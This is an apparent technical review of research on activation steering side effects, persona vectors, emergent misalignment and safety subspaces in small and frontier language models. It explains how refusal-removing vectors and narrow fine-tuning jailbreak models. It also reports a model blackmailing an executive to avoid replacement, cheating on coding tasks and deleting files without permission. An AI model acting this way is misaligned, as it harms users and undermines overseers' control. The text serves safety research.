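| Extrinsic hallucination | Errors on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Errors on questions about a supplied passage | 474 |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, anthropomorphism, user retention | about 110 each |
| Reasoning | Expert-level questions; grade-school science | 448; 500 |
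| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); sneaking | 790; 110 |
| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas; political views | 750; 750 |

A model shows brand bias if it favours its maker's products, anthropomorphism if it presents itself as a person, user retention if it tries to befriend the user, and sneaking if it changes the meaning of a text while rewriting it.

Siu and colleagues tested only vectors that remove refusal, because vectors that add it are known to cause blanket refusal. The refusal results therefore describe an attack, while the hallucination and bias results describe corrections a developer might want.

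They compared five steering methods:

- DIM takes a difference in means and ablates it.
- ACE uses the same kind of direction, but after removing the activation's component along it, adds back the average component from the contrasting examples.
- CAA is contrastive activation addition, applied only at tokens after the user's instruction.
- PCA adds the direction along which the activations of all the examples vary most.
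- LAT applies the same analysis to differences between randomly paired examples, using prompts that name the trait.

For each method and target, they tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth. For the three methods that add a vector, they also tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They kept the candidate that scored best on a separate validation set. In the standard setting, they first discarded candidates that changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions too much.

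### Effectiveness and entanglement

If y is a model's score on a test before steering and y′ is its score afterwards, the benchmark's two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)²]

Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieved on the datasets for the target. Raising accuracy from 85% to 88%, for example, achieves 3 of a possible 15 percentage points, or 20%. Entanglement is the typical size, in percentage points, of side effects on the untargeted datasets, whether good or bad.

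Siu and colleagues rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement, but the two measures are hard to compare because their units differ. A method can have a ratio of 5 even when its side effects are larger than its gain. For example, if accuracy starts at 85%, a gain of 1.5 points counts as an effectiveness of 10%, because it is 10% of the possible improvement. Dividing that by side effects of 2 points gives a ratio of 5.

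Entanglement also cannot be negative, so random changes push it up instead of cancelling out. Suppose steering has no systematic effect on sycophancy but changes 11 of the 110 answers, each in a random direction. The net change will typically be about three answers, so this test would show an entanglement of about 3 points. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the same rate of random changes would give only about 1 point. The social behaviours have the smallest tests, so their scores are the noisiest.

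Siu and colleagues used two further analyses to help separate real side effects from noise. They ran paired t-tests on the individual datasets, corrected for the large number of comparisons, and they split the squared changes into harmful and beneficial ones. If the changes were pure noise, about half of the squared total would be harmful.

### Which properties changed

The table gives entanglement in percentage points for the standard setting, averaged over models and methods, with the harmful share of the squared changes in brackets. It excludes political views, which have no better or worse direction, and effects within a category, such as the effect of implicit bias steering on explicit bias.

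| Property affected | Refusal removed | Steered against hallucination | Steered against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
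| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones were larger on average, so they made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

Social behaviours degraded most when refusal was the target. Noise of 3 points would account for very little of the 12.9-point change, and nearly all of the squared change was harmful. Sycophancy and user retention both got significantly worse. Siu and colleagues report that social behaviours degraded by as much as 76% across all the experiments. The smaller figures for hallucination and bias steering are less certain because noise adds in squares, so removing 3 points of it would reduce 4.2 to 2.9 and 3.7 to 2.2. GPT-4o judged these answers, and in earlier work its agreement with human raters on the same tests averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues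 therefore treat the results for social behaviours as indicative trends.

Ablation may lower the social scores partly because it removes refusal itself. A model that replies "I'm an AI and can't be your friend" is declining a request, and it passes the tests for user retention and anthropomorphism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* counts such replies to humanising requests as one of eleven kinds of refusal. If ablation removes these replies along with safety refusals, the scores would fall even without interference between separate traits. This explanation works less well for sycophancy, where the result fits the converse finding by Li and colleagues that steering toward sycophancy made jailbreaks more successful.

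Commonsense morality has a larger test, with 750 prompts, and all three kinds of steering mostly harmed it. Removing refusal lowered it by as much as 26%. The damage was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen. Explicit bias followed the same pattern, so jailbreaking a model does not necessarily make it more prejudiced or less moral.

Epistemic integrity is the only category where beneficial changes outweighed harmful ones. This is surprising because Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. both found that ablating refusal lowers TruthfulQA scores. However, the category also includes sneaking, which could have improved even if TruthfulQA scores fell.

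The refusal column partly reflects how well the interventions worked. On the validation set, DIM and ACE raised the attack success rate to between 54% and 80%. CAA, LAT and PCA never raised it above 7%, so they hardly removed refusal, but the averages include them. If those three methods caused no social side effects, DIM and ACE would have an entanglement above 20 points. Steering against bias never exceeded an effectiveness of 20%. At a starting accuracy of 85%, that is a gain of at most 3 points, about as large as the accompanying change in commonsense morality.

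Reasoning barely changed under any kind of steering, so a developer who checks only reasoning after steering would miss most of the side effects. Siu and colleagues also tested four models on 180 questions about long documents. Among about 110 comparisons, the largest changes were one rise and one fall of 6.1 points, or 11 questions. But Llama's unsteered score on this test was 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly detect damage in that model. The short reasoning tests are better evidence, because easy science questions leave plenty of room for scores to fall.

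### Political answers

Each political question offers a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion, and the score is the share of left-leaning choices. Steering against intrinsic hallucination shifted Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, and the shifts were largest when the filter was off. The conference abstract by Siu and colleagues gives the largest shifts as 21% to the right and 19% to the left, while another version of the paper gives 25% and 28%.

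These shifts are weak evidence of what users would read. In the standard experiments, Llama gave an answer outside the two options on 67% of the political prompts and Gemma did so on 35%, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. The researchers therefore ignored the written answer and counted whichever option the model gave the higher probability. A vector could reverse a slight preference between two options when the model would have chosen neither. The result still shows that the vectors affected computations unrelated to hallucination, and did so differently in the two models.

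### The same target with different side effects

In Llama, CAA and PCA each improved accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by roughly 50% relative to the unsteered model. Accuracy was still low, with the steered models answering only 11–12% of validation questions correctly. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination and improved some of the social behaviours, while CAA increased intrinsic hallucination.

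CAA and PCA reduced extrinsic hallucination by about the same amount, but of the two, only CAA increased intrinsic hallucination. Reducing one therefore does not always increase the other, and the harm from CAA was avoidable. This supports the idea that some interference comes from other information in the vector. Another pair of traits might still get worse under all five methods, so this result does not show that every pair is separable.

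Refusal and social behaviours may be such a pair. Every effective intervention against refusal also damaged social behaviours, in all three main models and in smaller versions of Qwen. But DIM and ACE both use a difference in means, so the damage from both is weak evidence that no other vector could avoid it.

Another weakness in the comparison between methods is that the selection procedure kept the candidate with the highest validation score even when none worked well. In Qwen 2.5 7B, all five methods scored between 13% and 14.5% on extrinsic hallucination, a difference of three questions on about 200 validation prompts. The chosen strengths for the three methods that add a vector were 2, −3 and −2. When no candidate has much effect, the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and that alone will make their side effects differ. In Gemma, four of the five methods had negative effectiveness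 against hallucination in the standard setting, meaning they made it worse, so their side effects were not a tradeoff for improvement.

Siu and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between methods. A difference in means should work best when one direction separates the two groups of examples cleanly, as it does for refusal. PCA and LAT may capture a more diffuse trait such as hallucination, but they also pick up unrelated variation. CAA acts at fewer tokens, which could limit both its benefits and its side effects. The researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also hypothesize that superposition is a general cause of interference, but their experiments do not test this.

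Conflicts also appeared within broad traits such as bias. With conditional steering, which applies a vector only to selected prompts, reducing implicit bias in Qwen could increase explicit bias. A more non-committal model would tend to score better on BBQ but worse on the explicit test, which requires the model to reject toxic statements. Sun and colleagues found a similar split between explicit and implicit racial bias after preference training.

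Siu and colleagues also steered the models toward commonsense morality. Qwen barely improved and Gemma improved moderately, while Llama's score rose by up to 21.2%. When steered with ACE or CAA, Llama also hallucinated less about supplied passages, but it became more biased on both tests and hallucinated more on the Wikipedia questions. A model's score for moral judgement is therefore a poor guide to its fairness, though people would expect the two to improve together.

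It is unclear how far these patterns apply to larger models. The three main models have about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the only comparison across sizes covers Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Siu and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable across these sizes. LAT had the best ratio for bias at all three, but DIM's ratio for bias rose from −2.75 to 0.54 to 6.88 as the model size increased, so a developer could not have predicted DIM's result at 7 billion parameters from its result at 1.5 billion.

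### Limiting how much the output changes

The filter in the standard setting used 171 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each candidate vector, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities for the first token of the answer. They discarded the candidate if the average across the prompts exceeded 0.1.

Turning the filter off made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. The table shows how much the filter reduced the effectiveness of some methods in Llama. The scores come from the validation set, and higher scores mean more successful steering.

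| Target and method | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, LAT | 1.2% | 57.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, PCA | 6.6% | 52.4% |
| Intrinsic hallucination avoided, LAT | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| Intrinsic hallucination avoided, PCA | 49.3% | 65.5% |

For PCA, the selected strength rose from 1 to 3 on both targets. Large pushes may disturb computations unrelated to the target, which would explain the extra interference. But scores on the target also improved, so a developer who keeps the filter on gives up some of the intended effect to avoid side effects.

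A filter based on ordinary instructions cannot detect a loss of refusal, because the model answers those instructions whether or not it can still refuse harmful ones. In Llama, DIM passed the filter but made the model answer nearly 80% of harmful validation requests. In Gemma, however, every DIM candidate for removing refusal failed. A developer who wants to protect refusal would need to add harmful prompts to the filter and check that the model still refuses them.

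The filter may also explain an apparent disagreement between two results. In the standard setting, steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points on average, but the methods Mahmoud and colleagues used to make Llama 3 8B more truthful caused large losses of refusal. When Siu and colleagues dropped the filter and used conditional steering, the vectors against intrinsic hallucination left Llama 3.1 partially jailbroken, far more explicitly biased and less moral. The small average is therefore not evidence that steering can substantially reduce hallucination without affecting refusal. The benchmark also uses plain harmful requests, which would not reveal the loss of resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found.

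### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering tries to avoid side effects by leaving most prompts alone. It compares the activation h with a condition vector c and applies the steering vector v only if the two are similar enough:

h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ

h′ = h otherwise

The threshold θ comes from validation prompts, and for some condition vectors steering applies below the threshold instead of above it. The same threshold rule can switch ablation on and off. Siu and colleagues set the condition by comparing prompts for the target with Alpaca instructions, and they did not use the filter in this setting.

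For refusal, the rule made steering as effective as it was without the filter and kept entanglement close to the standard level. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement. In Gemma, DIM with conditional steering cut errors on passages with inconsistent information by 54.5%.

Conditional steering did worse for bias. Siu and colleagues say this is because the bias prompts resemble the Alpaca instructions, so the rule applies steering too often. In Qwen, conditional steering against bias sharply reduced accuracy on the inconsistent passages.

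The validation results only partly support this explanation. They include an F1 score for each condition, which combines the share of target prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. For implicit bias in Gemma, three of the five methods had an F1 of 0.757. With equal numbers of bias and ordinary prompts, a condition would get this score if it detected every bias prompt but also fired on 64% of the ordinary ones. In Llama, however, all five methods scored between 0.960 and 0.974, so their conditions separated implicit bias prompts from Alpaca instructions very well.

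The format of the questions may matter more than their resemblance to Alpaca. The BBQ prompts are multiple-choice questions, while Alpaca consists of open instructions. A rule that detected multiple-choice questions would score well in validation but also fire on the tests of morality, misconceptions and political views. This shortcut would not have worked for the refusal rule, which had to separate harmful open requests from harmless ones. Counting how often each rule fires on each untargeted test would show whether format is the cause.

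Recognition also failed in Llama when the target was intrinsic hallucination. The model could become partially jailbroken only if the rule steered it on harmful requests, which have little in common with questions about a passage. A developer would therefore need to check the rule on prompts from every other safety test, as well as on ordinary instructions.

Even a condition that applied the vector to exactly the right prompts would not change the vector's effects on those prompts. For example, steering against bias should apply when a user asks a model to agree with a false stereotype, and any damage the vector does to truthfulness will then affect the answer.

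## Traits that shift together during training

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so an engineer can undo it by removing the vector. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the experiments on preference training and privacy showed that it can shift several traits at once. Researchers have since used directions in activation space to track these shifts, predict them from the training data and try to block them.

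### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. An automated pipeline starts from a written description of the trait and produces the two sets of answers by prompting the model to show the trait and then to avoid it. For a vector v, the movement that fine-tuning causes along it is

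shift = (mean h after fine-tuning − mean h before) · v / |v|

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on this work, describes a strong correlation between the shift and how strongly the fine-tuned model expresses the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed flagging suspicious datasets by projecting training data onto the vectors before fine-tuning. They found that training a model on maths problems with invalid solutions made it more inclined toward evil, even though mathematical errors are not malicious.

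A strong correlation makes the vectors useful for prediction, but doesn't show that each one measures only its own trait. If flawed data raised evil, sycophancy and hallucination together, the shift along the sycophancy vector would predict evil too. Testing whether a vector is specific to its trait requires datasets that change one trait without changing the others.

Such datasets may be hard to find. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* fine-tuned the same three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination, then measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

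| Model | After sycophancy data | After hallucination data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 91% |

The paper gives no attack success rates for the original models, so it is unclear how much refusal each dataset removed. But a gap of 43 to 53 points in every model is unlikely to be noise. One possible cause is that examples of invented answers also train a model not to say "I don't know". This might weaken safety refusals too, because Son and colleagues found that the two directions overlap.

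### Preventative steering

An engineer can suppress a trait after training by subtracting a multiple of its persona vector while the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it once training ends. Suppose the training data would normally shift activations by 5 along the vector. If steering supplies 4 of that, the weights need to learn only the remaining 1, so the finished model shifts by only 1. Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

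The audit of preventative steering also found little change in capability. Across the strengths tested, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in each model, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. However, the method only partly suppressed the traits. Fine-tuning raised trait expression to 89–100%, and at the highest steering strength, expression was still 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination.

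Subtracting the vectors at run time brought trait expression below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when the researchers steered Llama against hallucination and it fell to 40%. The comparison with preventative steering favours run-time steering, because the researchers applied the latter to the original models, which expressed the traits only 4–34% of the time. They also measured refusal only for preventative steering, so the results do not show which method is safer.

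The effect of preventative steering on refusal depended on the trait. With the hallucination vector, HarmBench attack success fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, and from 72% and 91% to about 5% in the two Qwen models. Hallucination scores fell much less, but they had started near 100%, so a model could have become less prone to hallucinate before its score dropped.

With the sycophancy vector, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen 14B, attack success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. But a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed the 17-point rise in Qwen 14B's unsafe compliance.

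### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples produces misconduct in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

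The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. This suggests the model had learned what kind of author writes insecure code without warning anyone, and had begun to answer like that author. But this difference does not appear in every model. When Nadaf repeated the training with Qwen 2.5 14B, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

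Training data other than insecure code can also produce the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same fields.

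### Evidence for a shared direction

Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare the two sets of fine-tuned models and see what the harmful answers had changed. Training on harmful answers strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The researchers then chose about 30 features per model and steered with them one at a time.

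Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, without any harmful training. This feature normally activates on prompts that try to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. It resembles a "toxic persona" feature that an earlier study found in GPT-4o, where steering also controlled emergent misalignment. In three models, steering with 50 random features from the same pool almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for the effect.

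However, the features are not all a single direction for bad character. Only 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 9B caused different kinds: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned models.

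Nadaf looked for a common structure before any harmful training, running the same answers through Qwen 2.5 14B once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described a careful one. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, which form a subspace. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

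Subspaces for writing style, found the same way, overlapped across subjects even more than those for character, at 0.80, so the overlap is not specific to character. The interventions are better evidence. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Separately, adding the persona component to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. Harmful training therefore seems to use a structure the model already has, at least in this one model.

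*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment directions in several fine-tuned models to three attention heads in the same locations. When the models processed fixed answers, activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another.

### A steering vector from a narrow task

If fine-tuning works by shifting activations along a harmful direction, adding the same shift to an untouched model should have a similar effect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with insecure code. They gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same 6,000 coding requests and computed, at each layer,

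v = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original model)

They then multiplied this vector by three and added it to the original model's activations at selected layers while the model read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT's harmful requests that each version answered coherently and harmfully.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus vector |
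|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also made Qwen 3.5 27B less safe. A control vector from secure code did not reduce safety by a comparable amount. If the secure-code and insecure-code vectors have similar lengths, this is evidence that the loss of safety is not just a general effect of disturbing the model's activations.

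Cao and colleagues call their result emergent misalignment, but they tested whether a model answers harmful requests. Betley and colleagues asked harmless questions and found harmful views in the model's answers. Cao and colleagues' result may therefore be closer to the loss of refusal that many other steering vectors cause.

The average shift that fine-tuning produced at these layers does not explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour unless it is amplified. Steering at a strength of 1 adds that shift, yet only 0.3% of answers from Qwen 3.5 27B were harmful, compared with 19.8% from the fine-tuned model. The rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where the output was mostly incoherent. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper gives 23.3% at a strength of 3 in its main comparison and 12.8% in its test of different strengths.

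### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects an unwanted concept's subspace out of every activation during training, much as Mahmoud and colleagues projected refusal features out of the gradient. The model then has to fit the data without using the concept. Like preventative steering, which instead adds the unwanted concept during training, concept ablation aims to remove the incentive to learn it.

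In Nadaf's experiment, which used the same kind of projection, the model showed no broad misalignment but also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Ablation need not always impair learning this much, since Casademunt and colleagues reported that their method reduced misalignment without worsening performance on the kind of data used in training.

Any method that stops a model from learning will also prevent emergent misalignment, so a useful test must also include a trait the model should learn. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed nine tests whose training data combined a desired trait with an undesired one. In one test, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French and tried to teach the model to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

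On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering did. The paper's own method, which attaches a small set of weights already trained on the undesired trait and discards them after training, did better than both. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varied between tests. Methods that suppressed the undesired trait more strongly generally preserved less of the desired one. Speaking French has no obvious connection with recommending dangerous sports, so part of this loss probably comes from imprecise methods rather than from a representation that the two traits share.

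Stopping training early may take less work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models saved every few steps during training on insecure code and found that, on average, they had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. The narrow skill and the broad misconduct therefore developed largely at different times. The paper considers concept ablation the better trade-off, but notes that it requires new interpretability work for each model.

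### Training for warmth

Developers have ordinary reasons to make a model friendlier, but doing so can also change other traits. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The training data contained 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and facts.

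The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for task and model, the average increase was 7.4 points. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as greater sycophancy. But the warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so the wrong belief widened the gap by about 4 points.

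Four controls help to isolate warmth as the cause:

- General knowledge and mathematical reasoning barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused plain harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Three models fine-tuned on cold, direct versions of the same replies ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.
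- Instructing three models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The cold fine-tuning is the most informative control because it rules out damage from fine-tuning in general. It does not fully isolate warmth, since the cold replies were also more direct and concise. The rewriting could also have introduced errors. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals, too few to reliably reveal softened corrections if they were rare. They did not examine activations, so the study shows that the traits shifted together but not that they share a direction.

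### Steering in frontier models

Most of these experiments use small open models, but Anthropic has published results for two of its own frontier models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and projected out the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text.

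The emotion vectors changed behaviour not obviously connected with emotional tone. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model learns that a company will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks. When the "desperate" vector caused cheating, the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and showed no sign of emotion, so a developer who read only the output might not notice the cause.

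Calm looks like a useful correction on these tests, but not on others. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it harsher. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that adding the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more likely. The researchers tested this by cutting off real coding sessions just before the destructive action and letting the model continue.

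In Mythos Preview, the positive emotion vectors made the model stop to think less often before acting. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and persona vectors for "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist", made it deliberate more and cause less damage. The tests on Sonnet and Mythos differ too much to establish a contradiction, but they show that a vector can reduce one kind of misconduct in one model while a similar vector increases another kind in the other.

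Some vectors had narrower effects. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representation of being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. All the Mythos experiments used earlier versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one.

### A shared character or mixed data

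Traits might shift together because the model represents them as parts of one character, so that evidence of one fault implies the others, or because the training examples show several traits at once. Better data could be enough to address the second cause, but an engineer would have to intervene inside the model to address the first.

Nadaf's results favour a shared character, since the persona subspace existed before the harmful training and altering it changed behaviour in both directions. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, broad misalignment increased, and it was higher than when Nadaf merged the weight changes from separate training runs. One would expect this if the model treats bad answers in several subjects as stronger evidence about who is speaking.

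Whether fine-tuning causes misalignment also depends on the form of the data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Although these documents activated the features, fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. This may be because a harmful answer to a user's question teaches the model how the assistant behaves, while a story about a villain teaches it what villains do.

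Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview better supports the data explanation. Cheating and overeagerness increased during post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. A single good or bad character would not easily produce that mixture. The researchers struggled to explain the changes in terms of particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features changed during training. But they searched the training data for key phrases and traced some of the misconduct to examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

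Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no loss of refusal, but they used plain harmful requests, which often fail to reveal weaker resistance to attacks. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, and they report fewer successful jailbreaks in tests on four models. The link between warmth and weak refusal therefore depends at least partly on the training examples. Sycophancy could be tested similarly by training a model on warm replies that firmly correct the user, then checking whether it still becomes more likely to agree with false claims.

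## The search for a separate safety subspace

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless. If safety occupied its own subspace of the weights, developers could protect it by keeping later training out of that subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models for such a subspace in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) and concluded that safety is entangled with general learning. Their paper makes the strongest case against isolating safety, although some of their tests could have missed a small safety subspace.

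### Building a candidate subspace

Most of a model's weights belong to matrices that turn one vector into another. Let W₀ be one such matrix in a base model, and W_A the same matrix after the developer's alignment training. The alignment update is the difference,

Δ_A = W_A − W₀

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ_A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps the input to a multiple of u that is proportional to the input's coordinate along v. The u vectors are mutually orthogonal, as are the v vectors. The singular value σ gives the size of each piece, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. The first k u vectors span the candidate safety subspace. If U is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then P = UUᵀ projects onto that subspace.

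Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on new data, which produced a further update Δ_T. They then added only part of that update to the aligned model:

parallel: W_A + PΔ_T

orthogonal: W_A + (I − P)Δ_T

The parallel version keeps the changes that write into the candidate subspace, and the orthogonal version keeps the rest. Some comparison subspaces of equal size came from randomly chosen singular vectors of Δ_A, and others came from random matrices.

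### Useful and harmful training use the same directions

They trained each model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers to AdvBench's harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows the effect of keeping a quarter of the directions. The random quarter comes from the singular vectors of Δ_A.

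| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after training | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm score, before → after training | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
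| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Neither update was concentrated in the top directions. The share of each update's squared size that remained after projection grew in proportion to the number of directions used, whether they were top or random. But changes along the top directions generally affected behaviour more, for maths as well as for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is highly sensitive to changes along these directions, whatever it is being trained to do.

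The effect is less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. In the three largest models, the top quarter differs from the random quarter by only one point of maths accuracy, about the standard error of the test. The differences in harm are clearer. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter kept 36% of the increase in harm and the random quarter kept 10%. The top directions may therefore matter more for safety than for maths, though they are not exclusive to safety.

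### Removing directions from a contaminated update

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful answers into the maths data, at 20% of the training set. They then used the orthogonal projection to remove the candidate subspace from the resulting update. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones but reduced accuracy more sharply, so it was a worse way to filter out harmfulness than removing directions at random.

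The tables for this experiment seem to report the parallel projection instead, since their captions name it and the scores approach those of the full update as the fraction of directions grows. The results give mixed support to the conclusion. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full update raised maths accuracy from 13% to 37% and the harm score from 2.80 to 3.60. The top quarter of directions gave 20% and 2.90, and a random quarter gave 16% and 2.90, so the top directions accounted for more of the accuracy gain but no more of the increase in harm. In Qwen 2.5 7B, both quarters gave 75% accuracy, but the harm score was 1.55 for the top quarter and 1.41 for the random one.

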